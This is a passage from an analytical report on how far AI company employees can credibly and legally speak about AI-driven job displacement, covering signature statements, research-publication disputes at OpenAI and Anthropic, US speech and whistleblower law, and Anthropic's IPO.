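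### Do people believe speakers who argue against their own interest?

Experiments suggest that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

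Adam Berinsky found something similar in American politics. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), he tested ways to correct the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would set up "death panels" to decide who got treatment. A denial from a Republican, whose party opposed the law, tended to work better than the same denial from a less surprising source.

An AI company employee who warns about job losses is less clearly speaking against their own interest than the criminal who wants stronger courts, though many readers will see the two as similar. The criminal's interest in weaker courts is obvious, but an OpenAI employee who says that AI may transform the economy is also saying that OpenAI's product may be extraordinarily valuable. The experiments also measure only whether audiences believe a speaker, and audiences can misjudge the speaker's interest.

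*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) distinguishes speakers who hide what they know from speakers whose background has distorted what they know. People who read a politician's pro-environment speech found it more persuasive if his background or his audience had led them to expect a pro-business one. A warning from inside an AI company gives some reassurance that staff are not hiding their worries, but none about distortion. Someone who spends every day among people who expect rapid progress may honestly overestimate how fast the rest of the economy will change.

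### How far one signature should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, puts numbers on these considerations. A reader might think there is a 30 percent chance that large-scale displacement is coming, and then learn that an insider has signed. To revise that probability, the reader needs to estimate how likely the insider was to sign if displacement is coming, and how likely if it is not.

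Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.6. The new belief is (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6), which is 0.24 ÷ 0.66, or about 36 percent. Suppose instead that the insider is much harder to persuade, and would sign with probability 0.5 if displacement is coming and 0.1 if it is not. The new belief is then 0.15 ÷ 0.22, or about 68 percent. The table shows the same calculations for 1,000 imaginary futures, 300 of them with large-scale displacement.

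| | Insider who signs easily | Insider who rarely signs |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, and displacement comes | 240 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Signs, and displacement does not come | 420 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Belief after a signature | 36 percent | 68 percent |
| Belief after a refusal | 18 percent | 19 percent |

The reluctant insider is less likely to sign in either case, and is more persuasive for that reason. How much a signature should persuade depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A ratio of 1 would give the reader no information, and the ratio is 1.3 for the easy signer and 5 for the reluctant one.

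An easy signer can be acting in good faith. "We Must Act Now" describes only what "may" or "could" happen, so someone who gives large-scale displacement only a one-in-five chance can honestly sign it. The Platformer journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the text "fairly anodyne", like most statements that 200 people will sign. Platformer readers who accept his description should use numbers close to 0.8 and 0.6.

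A signature on a weak text can also hide strong views. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement even though he told Guggenheim it was "too weak" because it set no principle for governments to follow. Readers can't tell from the list that his views differ from those of McCrory, who expects no visible effect on unemployment within a year.

Refusals would also be informative if they were known. In the table, learning that an insider had declined to sign should lower the reader's belief to 18 or 19 percent. Altman and Amodei are absent from the press lists, but that doesn't show they refused, since the organisers may never have asked them. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* that same month, so he doesn't object to joint statements in general.

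### Why ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

SiliconANGLE (2026) put the number of Anthropic and OpenAI employees on the launch list at nearly two dozen, while PYMNTS put it at sixteen, ten of them from Anthropic. Treating their signatures as independent evidence would overstate how much they should persuade a reader. If each employee had a 0.8 probability of signing if mass displacement were coming and 0.6 if it were not, ten independent signatures should raise the reader's belief in mass displacement from 30 percent to 88 percent, and sixteen should raise it to 98 percent. Almost nobody would accept that sixteen names under a statement full of "may" and "could" had made mass displacement nearly certain.

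Ten Anthropic employees share much of their evidence. They use the same unreleased models, read the same internal research and hear the same forecasts from the same executives. Many also hold shares in the company, and people who thought AI was unimportant would seldom have applied to work there. If all ten relied on one internal forecast and would have signed together or not at all, their signatures would provide only as much evidence as one, and the reader's belief should rise no higher than 36 percent.

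The truth lies somewhere between these cases. Suppose ten colleagues each forecast job losses, and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.5. The average of their forecasts is then slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Adding more colleagues hardly helps. *Pacing the Frontier* listed 533 Anthropic employees at the end of July, and at that correlation the average of 533 forecasts would still be no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

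Employees of different companies are more independent, though not fully. Hitzig and Coxon both worked at OpenAI before they joined Anthropic. The academics are not fully independent either, since the organisers gathered some signatures through friends and colleagues. Buie-Moltz names Roshni Raveendhran, who teaches at Korinek's business school, among the first signatories, along with several others from their university.

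McCrory's essay shows that Anthropic's staff do not all repeat a single view about jobs. He uses the same company data as Amodei but is much less worried about the next year or so. Their disagreement shows outsiders that the evidence allows more than one conclusion, which they could not learn from a list of people who all signed the same 88-word statement.

A signature from a known sceptic is closer to independent evidence. Lichtenberg argued on launch day that the economists' admission of ignorance was credible because it came from people like Acemoglu, who had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless". Acemoglu has no job at an AI company and would have been unlikely to sign a routine statement of industry enthusiasm. But he signed mainly because the statement called for redirecting AI, which he could support whether or not he expected large-scale displacement, so his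 admission that AI's recent acceleration surprised him is better evidence about displacement than his signature.

### What signing cost three kinds of employee

Sarah Friar probably had the most to lose, because investors study a finance chief's words closely when a company is about to sell shares, and a phrase like "large-scale job displacement" could prompt awkward questions from customers or legislators. But OpenAI had floated taxes on automated labour three months earlier, so she went no further in public than her employer had. A buyer of the shares might even welcome the claim that AI may become radically more powerful. Her signature would have been stronger evidence that she meant it if the text had asked for a specific tax on AI profits, because she would then have been arguing for a smaller return to shareholders just before the sale.

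Refusing to sign may have hurt in-house economists more than signing. Leading figures in Chatterji and McCrory's profession signed in large numbers, and their employers had already called for preparation. A failed forecast damages an economist's reputation, but this statement contains no forecast. McCrory took a bigger risk with his essay, since anyone can check in July 2027 whether unemployment has risen noticeably. The essay also contradicted the tone of his chief executive's warnings. It is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than his signature is, although a company that sells AI to employers may not object to the claim that AI has caused no unemployment.

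Researchers such as Noam Brown and Boaz Barak risked little by signing. If the economy barely changes, few computer scientists will think less of them for having worried, and Barak also has his professorship at Harvard. If Jeff Dean had already decided by 13 July to leave Google, which announced his departure soon afterwards, he had even less reason to care what his employer thought. Confidentiality agreements and unvested shares could make other kinds of statement far riskier for all of them, but seem to have mattered little for a text this mild.

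A staff member who signs "We Must Act Now" is therefore much more like the table's easy signer than its reluctant one. The signature should raise a reader's belief in large-scale displacement by a few percentage points at most, and further signatures from the same company should add little. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that people who know the technology and the companies' finances well do not find the possibility of such displacement absurd.

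### What a survey of all staff would show

A list of signatures records only the people who agreed to sign, and the launch announcement does not give the number of company employees the organisers invited or the number who declined. Suppose Anthropic had 5,000 employees and ten signed. The organisers might have approached only ten economists at a company where nearly everyone agreed, or they might have approached everyone and 4,990 people refused. The signatures alone would not show which had happened.

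A survey could distinguish these cases. It could ask every employee to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as American unemployment exceeding 10 percent within five years because of AI, and publish the full spread of answers. Readers could then see whether the people who build the models expect more displacement than the economists do, and whether employees with large shareholdings answer differently from those with none. The answers would have to be anonymous. Almost a quarter of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134, withheld their names from the public list, so many employees evidently think that speaking openly is risky.

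The wording would need care. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. When asked about tasks, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every one better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Events have since overtaken many of the researchers' 2023 forecasts, but the gap still suggests that even experts may not have settled views on automation, and a request for a signature would never reveal this.

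Anthropic already surveys its staff, as the answers quoted by Futurism show, so a survey on jobs would not be hard to run. An outside pollster could more easily promise anonymity and publish results that embarrassed the company. Employees who share the same evidence could still all be wrong in the same direction. But if the pollster repeated the questions every year, outsiders could compare old answers with what later happened and see whether working at a frontier AI developer makes people better at forecasting the job market.

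## How free are company staff to speak about economic harm?

Employees of frontier AI developers can usually say publicly that AI may displace workers, as the signatories of "We Must Act Now" did. They have much less freedom to publish what they learn from company data. Their employers can review research before it is published, and American law gives little protection to someone who discloses unpublished findings about job losses.

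### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Tom Cunningham, later one of the statement's organisers, worked on OpenAI's Economic Research team, where he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR. He left in September 2025. That December, WIRED reported on his farewell message to colleagues, in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job displacement and preferred positive findings. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) gives the example of a report that OpenAI's products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

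Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's criticism in an internal memo. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should offer solutions along with bad news, which is reasonable, or that it should withhold bad news until it has a solution. Economists can often measure job losses long before anyone knows what to do about them, so the second policy would delay the early evidence that governments most need.

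OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Ronnie Chatterji as chief economist, and that the work covered possible disruptions as well as benefits. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a growing team can publish more papers and still hold back the unfavourable ones. But eWeek does not identify any paper that OpenAI blocked, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers objected to a paper's conclusions or to its quality.

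WIRED also reported that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes Lehane as a veteran political operative who previously worked in communications and policy at Airbnb. The executive who oversees the research is therefore also responsible for persuading the governments that will read it. This is a conflict of interest even if Lehane has never interfered with a paper. A 2025 OpenAI job advertisement combines the same two tasks, describing the team as a hub for "understanding and communicating" AI's economic implications.

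Miles Brundage complained about publishing limits a year before WIRED's report. He led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which included the economists until shortly before he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI's work was now reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Meyer put it more strongly, reporting that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in published research.

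Brundage's complaint was not specifically about jobs, and he still encouraged people to work at OpenAI. That makes him a more credible witness to the limits on publishing than someone who left in anger. The economists moved to Chatterji's department as Brundage was leaving, so strict review of publications began before they had the reporting line that WIRED described. Changing who they report to would probably not be enough to end the strict review.

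### What OpenAI has published since

In April 2026 OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which was less reassuring than its coverage suggested. The report sorts 921 occupations into four groups. About 18 percent of American jobs are at higher risk of automation in the short term, and another 24 percent "may see declining employment" although they will still need people. Together these two groups contain about 62 million jobs. A further 12 percent of jobs could grow because of AI, and 46 percent are likely to change less. Richmond stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses.

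OpenAI's own summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which the company files under Global Affairs, describes the second group more gently. It says that these jobs are "likely to reorganize rather than disappear" and that some activities may need less labour, but it doesn't repeat the phrase about declining employment. Morningstar's article *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* went further. It presented the study as a challenge to gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs at higher risk, and didn't mention that employment might also fall in a larger group of jobs.

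The classification depends partly on guesses by OpenAI's own model. Richmond asked GPT-5.4 how much more customers would buy of each occupation's output if its price fell by 10 percent. Suppose the price falls because the work needs 10 percent less labour. If customers then buy 8 percent more, 100 jobs become about 97, but if they buy 15 percent more, 100 jobs become about 104. A fairly small error in the model's guess can therefore make a shrinking occupation look like a growing one.

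The model's estimates show no clear bias toward OpenAI. For teachers, it estimated that a 10 percent price cut would raise demand by 3 to 4.5 percent, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites implies about 7 percent. The model's lower figure makes job losses look more likely.

According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), the report also found that AI could in theory handle 90 percent of tasks in the highest-risk occupations, but that workers use it for less than a quarter of that. Unemployment has risen less in those occupations than in the group facing the least immediate change. OpenAI acknowledges that AI may still have had an effect, since the first signs may appear in hiring or wages.

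Chatterji has been more reassuring in person. 杨 reports in *AI会带来失业？* that he told central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026 that the feared mass job losses had not materialised. He still signed "We Must Act Now" weeks later. Peter McCrory also signed it while holding the same view of the present.

The April report shows that OpenAI does publish some work on possible job losses. WIRED's sources could still be right that unfavourable findings are harder to publish, because a company can more easily release a report that sorts jobs by risk than a measurement of jobs its customers have already cut.

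OpenAI also reviews some research by outsiders. In June 2026 it launched the Economic Research Exchange, which it says should produce "credible, independent evidence" (OpenAI, 2026). Each project receives $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $115,000 over a year. In its request for proposals, OpenAI promises researchers independence in study design and analysis, but it gives them the data under a confidentiality agreement and requires them to publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path" (OpenAI, 2026).

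The purposes of that review include privacy, accuracy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy reviewer can reasonably ask an economist to remove a figure about a small group of users. A reviewer who judges context could ask the economist to soften a conclusion or put good news beside it. The request does not specify who makes the final decision if the economist disagrees. A promise to release every paper after a fixed period, with OpenAI's objections attached, would protect independence much better.

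Staff can sometimes publish outside their official role. An OpenAI employee co-wrote a study of online freelancing as individual research, with a note that she had not written it in an official capacity. The study used job postings from a freelance platform, so it did not depend on OpenAI's usage data. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that the study found that, for skills AI can replace, demand shifted away from expert workers after ChatGPT's launch. By contrast, when OpenAI studied freelancers with the platform Upwork, its announcement, *Work at the Frontier*, highlighted larger budgets for AI-related projects.

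### Anthropic's practice

Anthropic's economists work in Jack Clark's Institute, not the Public Policy team, so they are further from the company's lobbyists than OpenAI's economists are. But Clark has a large financial interest in Anthropic. It is not publicly clear who has the final say over a paper, and Brad Carson's complaint about withheld papers could apply to Anthropic as easily as to OpenAI.

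OpenAI now releases usage data, much as Anthropic does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and outsiders can download the data and compare them with employment figures. In its request for proposals, OpenAI rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances", so outsiders can't check its classifications, just as they can't check Anthropic's.

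Anthropic has published results that are awkward for it. Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment findings undercut Dario Amodei's warnings, and their tentative evidence that hiring of young people has weakened is unwelcome to a company that sells AI to employers.

A clearer example is an experiment on skills, carried out at Anthropic, that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026. In it, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, against 67 percent for those who worked without one. The result reflects badly on the kind of product Anthropic sells, particularly when beginners use it.

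Anthropic therefore has the better visible record, but nobody outside either company can count the papers it chose not to publish. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials before they know the results. If AI developers announced each economic study when it began, outsiders could see which ones were never published.

### What American law protects

The First Amendment does not protect employees from private employers. Its text restricts Congress, and courts also apply it to the rest of the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to the states. A public university therefore can't freely dismiss a professor for an opinion about AI, but OpenAI can dismiss an economist for one unless some other law or a contract prevents it. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer needs no reason to dismiss them.

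California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, offers more protection. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities or influencing them by threatening dismissal. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes supporting a cause as well as a party or candidate. An employee who signs a statement asking governments to act on job displacement therefore has a good argument that the law applies. But the employer may still discipline or dismiss the employee for nonpolitical reasons, such as releasing confidential figures or claiming to speak for the company.

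Federal labour law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to appeals to legislators and support for workers elsewhere, but not to causes too remote from employees' own working lives. OpenAI engineers who jointly protested that AI was replacing the company's engineers would have a strong case, but a weaker one if they protested about call-centre jobs at other firms. The law does not cover supervisors or senior managers, so it would not help Sarah Friar or Clark.

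Whistleblower laws usually protect only employees who report illegal conduct or a danger to safety. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the authorities about something they reasonably believe is illegal. Selling software that lets a bank employ fewer clerks is legal, so the law does not protect an employee who reports the resulting job losses.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, also lets employees report some dangers that break no law. The danger must be a specific and substantial one to public health or safety, resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without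 meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

A million redundancies would not meet this definition, because they would come from thousands of separate business decisions and lost wages are not damage to property. Most in-house economists would not be protected anyway, since SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There is a practical reason to exclude job losses, which are a normal result of productive technology. A law that protected every disclosure about them would expose almost any company's automation plans to the public.

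### Confidentiality and the share sale

Technology companies' contracts normally forbid employees to disclose unpublished research, customer information and product data, even after they leave. Non-disparagement terms go further because they can stop people from criticising a company using only public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements that they could not reveal, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. The collection *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* records that the company then said it would not take equity from anyone who refused to sign. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that a group of current and former employees complained about such terms in the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024.

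Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. This exception does not cover someone who wants to tell Congress about a harm that is legal.

A planned share sale gives staff another reason to stay silent. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company can't offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and its written offers afterwards must follow rules on what a prospectus contains. Regulators interpret "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine published it shortly before the sale. Breaking the rules can delay a sale or let buyers demand their money back.

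Anthropic filed the registration statement for its IPO on 26 October 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave little more than the stock exchange and ticker symbol, and said the offering would be made "only by means of a prospectus". In November the company set a price range that would raise about $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*.

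The rules allow a company to keep releasing the factual information it regularly publishes for customers, so Anthropic could probably continue its usage reports. Forecasts are riskier, because if an executive predicts that Claude will replace a third of call-centre workers, investors may take this as a prediction about sales. An economist who speaks only for herself is not offering shares on the company's behalf, but a cautious lawyer may still advise her to wait. The rules are also more relaxed about statements that do not mention the share sale and are made more than 30 days before a filing. Anthropic's employees signed "We Must Act Now" at its launch, 105 days before the company's filing, so this was unlikely to cause trouble.

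Selling shares also forces companies to disclose some risks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety. If management believes that public warnings from staff can hurt the business, it has a commercial reason to discourage them even where the law allows them.

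### An economist who wants to tell Congress

Suppose an economist in San Francisco works for an AI developer that is about to sell shares. She studies 400 of its business customers, which together employed 200,000 customer-service workers. Within a year of adopting the company's AI agent, these customers cut those jobs by 30 percent, while similar firms without it cut 5 percent. If the agent caused the difference, it eliminated about 50,000 jobs. Her manager says her paper needs more work but gives no date for publication, and she wants to tell a Senate committee what she found.

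Her safest choice is to meet the committee's staff in her own time and describe what she expects to happen, using only public evidence. California's protection of political activity would probably cover her. But she would be leaving out the unpublished figures that would make her evidence valuable, and the committee could hear much the same from a university professor.

An employee who hands over an internal paper on economic harm probably breaks her contract. Whistleblower laws would not help her if she has found neither a crime nor a catastrophic risk. Labour law would not help much either if she is acting alone and on behalf of other companies' workers. She could lose her job and unvested shares, and the company could sue her.

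A subpoena would change her position, because a private confidentiality agreement does not generally excuse a witness from answering Congress. California courts have also long protected employees who refuse to lie to legislators. In *Petermann v. Teamsters* (1959), a union employee said he was dismissed for telling the truth to a committee of the state legislature, and the court let him sue. But the senators must know what to ask for, and she may not be free to tell them that the paper exists.

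The share sale could give her another way to report her findings. If the company states in its prospectus that it has seen no evidence of customers replacing staff with its agent, her study suggests that it is misleading investors. She could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop such reports. Once the shares are listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also protect her if she reported suspected shareholder fraud to a member of Congress. But if the prospectus warns that the agent may displace workers, she probably has no fraud to report, even if the job losses are enormous.

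She should therefore see her own lawyer before contacting anyone in government, and ask her manager in writing what the paper still needs. If the company keeps delaying, she could suggest that the committee ask every frontier AI developer for its unpublished studies of job displacement. She would reveal nothing about her own paper by suggesting this, and the committee could obtain the paper by subpoenaing the companies, without making her the source.

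## Where do company interests conflict with the public interest?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form. Workers who lose their jobs to Claude or ChatGPT are surely among the people affected, but only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. A trust with financially disinterested trustees elects most of Anthropic's board, while the company's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other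 matters. Displaced workers have no vote, so without new laws they depend on the directors' goodwill and on how far the company's interests match their own.

### Alarm and the share price

Warnings of vast economic change can greatly increase an AI company's value. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that AI takes over much of the world's paid work. They would value a leading developer at $8 trillion if that happened and $0.8 trillion if it didn't, so it is worth $1.52 trillion today. If a series of warnings raises the chance to 15 percent, the company is worth $1.88 trillion, a gain of $360 billion. But if the same warnings also lead investors to expect governments to take a quarter of the $8 trillion in tax, the company is worth only $1.58 trillion, and most of the gain disappears. Shareholders therefore benefit most from warnings that describe the change vividly without making clear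 who will pay for it.

The starting value in this example is close to Anthropic's own. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) valued the company at over $1.3 trillion, while *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) gave $1.5 trillion. The higher figure probably reflects the opening minutes of trading, when the shares briefly passed $111.

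The investors and analysts quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gave ordinary reasons for optimism, such as fast growth, high margins and an operating profit. One pointed out that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. None cited Anthropic's warnings about jobs.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the dangers and tries to make the company sound as normal as possible. This is some evidence that those warnings were not mainly a sales pitch, since a prospectus would be a natural place to repeat them. The prospectus does tell investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but companies list risks in a prospectus largely because investors can sue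 over the ones they leave out.

Alarm about AI can also hurt the companies that raise it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that companies that build something powerful enough to scare people should expect governments to intervene.

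In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei says he warns about job displacement so that policymakers and companies have time to adapt. He rejects the view, common in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", because he thinks people are right to see real risks. The essay came out nine days after Anthropic announced that it had filed a draft prospectus with regulators, but by then he had been warning about entry-level jobs for a year.

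Newcomer and Dotan (2026) argue that Anthropic's call for regulation is good marketing because it is sincere. If they are right, the conflict would remain even if Amodei means what he says, since a sincere warning can also raise a share price. It would help more if he named a tax rate, because investors could then subtract the tax from the gains he predicts.

### Rules that burden rivals

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, used laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays to explain how regulation wins support. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or agree about anything else. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to help those who did.

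David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, in effect accused Anthropic of presenting its commercial interests as concern for the public. In October 2025, after Jack Clark published an essay about fear of AI, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He had also accused it of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

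The mechanism Sacks had in mind is real. Many compliance costs, such as lawyers, audits and reports, are similar for large and small firms. If these costs come to $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends 1 percent of it on compliance. A developer with $7 billion, about Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, spends 0.07 percent. An established company can therefore gain from a rule it dislikes if the rule hurts its rivals more.

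Amodei (2025) replied a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. He also said that Anthropic would prefer one federal standard to separate state laws, and had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it offered no federal alternative.

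The exemption is a good answer to Sacks. The final law does place a few duties on smaller developers, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but only if they train models with an enormous amount of computing power, which few start-ups can afford. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want start-ups that build products on Claude to thrive and still want those that train competing models to struggle.

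Amodei's proposals of June 2026 are more vulnerable to the charge of serving company interests. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a computing threshold, and governments to have the power to block unsafe ones. A three-month delay would hurt a new company with one product more than an established company with several. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download also face the problem that they cannot recall a model that later fails a test. The rules could still benefit the public, just as closing liquor shops on Sundays might have reduced drinking even though bootleggers profited. Legislators can judge a rule by its effects without first working out its supporters' motives.

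The same caution applies to opponents of regulation. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story to argue that AI executives who ask for regulation are bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns shares in many AI companies that would gain from weaker rules.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Thirteen months after Sacks's post, a very different group accused Anthropic of using regulation to serve itself. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It also says the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and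 concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, activists who want a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the group a "rare coalition". People who disagree so widely about AI are unlikely to share a single motive for signing.

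Some members of the coalition also have commercial interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin runs one AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing the downloadable models that strict testing rules could restrict. They may well fully believe the statement, but damage to Anthropic's reputation just before its share sale could also help their businesses.

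*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The charge is hard to assess because the Center's statement does not name a law. Sacks complained of nearly the opposite, that Anthropic had encouraged too many such bills. Both could be right if Anthropic wants rules that are strict enough to burden rivals but loose enough for its own plans. But a company that sincerely favoured moderate regulation would attract the same two complaints, so we cannot tell from the lobbying record alone which description fits.

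The charge about racing has better support. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that a company that builds dangerous technology because others would build it anyway has a special duty to change those circumstances. He also asks whether being paid billions of dollars along the way changes the moral question, but does not answer.

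Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson responded to similar criticism by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and saying that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The signatories object to Anthropic taking risks that it openly describes, so its openness does not address their complaint. Their statement does not mention jobs, but it is relevant to Anthropic's economic proposals because a company that relaxes its safety promises under commercial pressure might also relax a promise to pay its "fair share".

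### Moving the cost of displacement to taxpayers

A company that sells AI earns money when a customer replaces its staff, while the staff and the public bear most of the cost. Suppose a bank pays 100 employees a total of $6 million a year, or $60,000 each, and an AI system can do their work for $1.5 million a year. The bank saves $4.5 million a year. The 100 people find new jobs at $40,000 and together lose $2 million a year. Wage insurance that covered half of this loss would cost taxpayers $1 million a year. The bank gains more than the workers lose, so the country as a whole is better off.

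Now suppose the system costs $5.5 million, which just covers the expense of running it. The bank saves only $500,000 and the workers still lose $2 million, so the country is $1.5 million worse off. The bank goes ahead anyway, because other people bear the loss. If the bank or the developer had to pay for the wage insurance, this replacement would no longer be profitable, but the cheaper one still would be. Making companies pay would therefore prevent replacements that do more harm than good and allow the rest.

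American employers who lay off more people pay a higher unemployment insurance tax, up to a limit. An employer that replaces workers with an AI system would therefore bear part of the cost of their unemployment benefits, but the company that sold it the system would pay nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested new taxes that might change this, but neither has given rates.

Public compensation can also reduce political opposition to displacement. In 1962 Congress created a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, partly because President Kennedy needed votes for lower tariffs. Union leaders later dismissed the aid as "burial insurance". An AI developer has a similar reason to favour generous payments to displaced workers, especially if taxpayers fund them. The payments may still be the right policy, since workers need the income whatever the developer's motive.

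Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, finds the same imbalance in Anthropic's prospectus. The company lists job displacement as something that could hurt its own business, but does not estimate the harm its products could do to other people. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people outside the company. The statement would be most useful if it reported how many jobs Anthropic's customers had cut after adopting Claude, because a government can't charge a company for displacement that nobody has measured.

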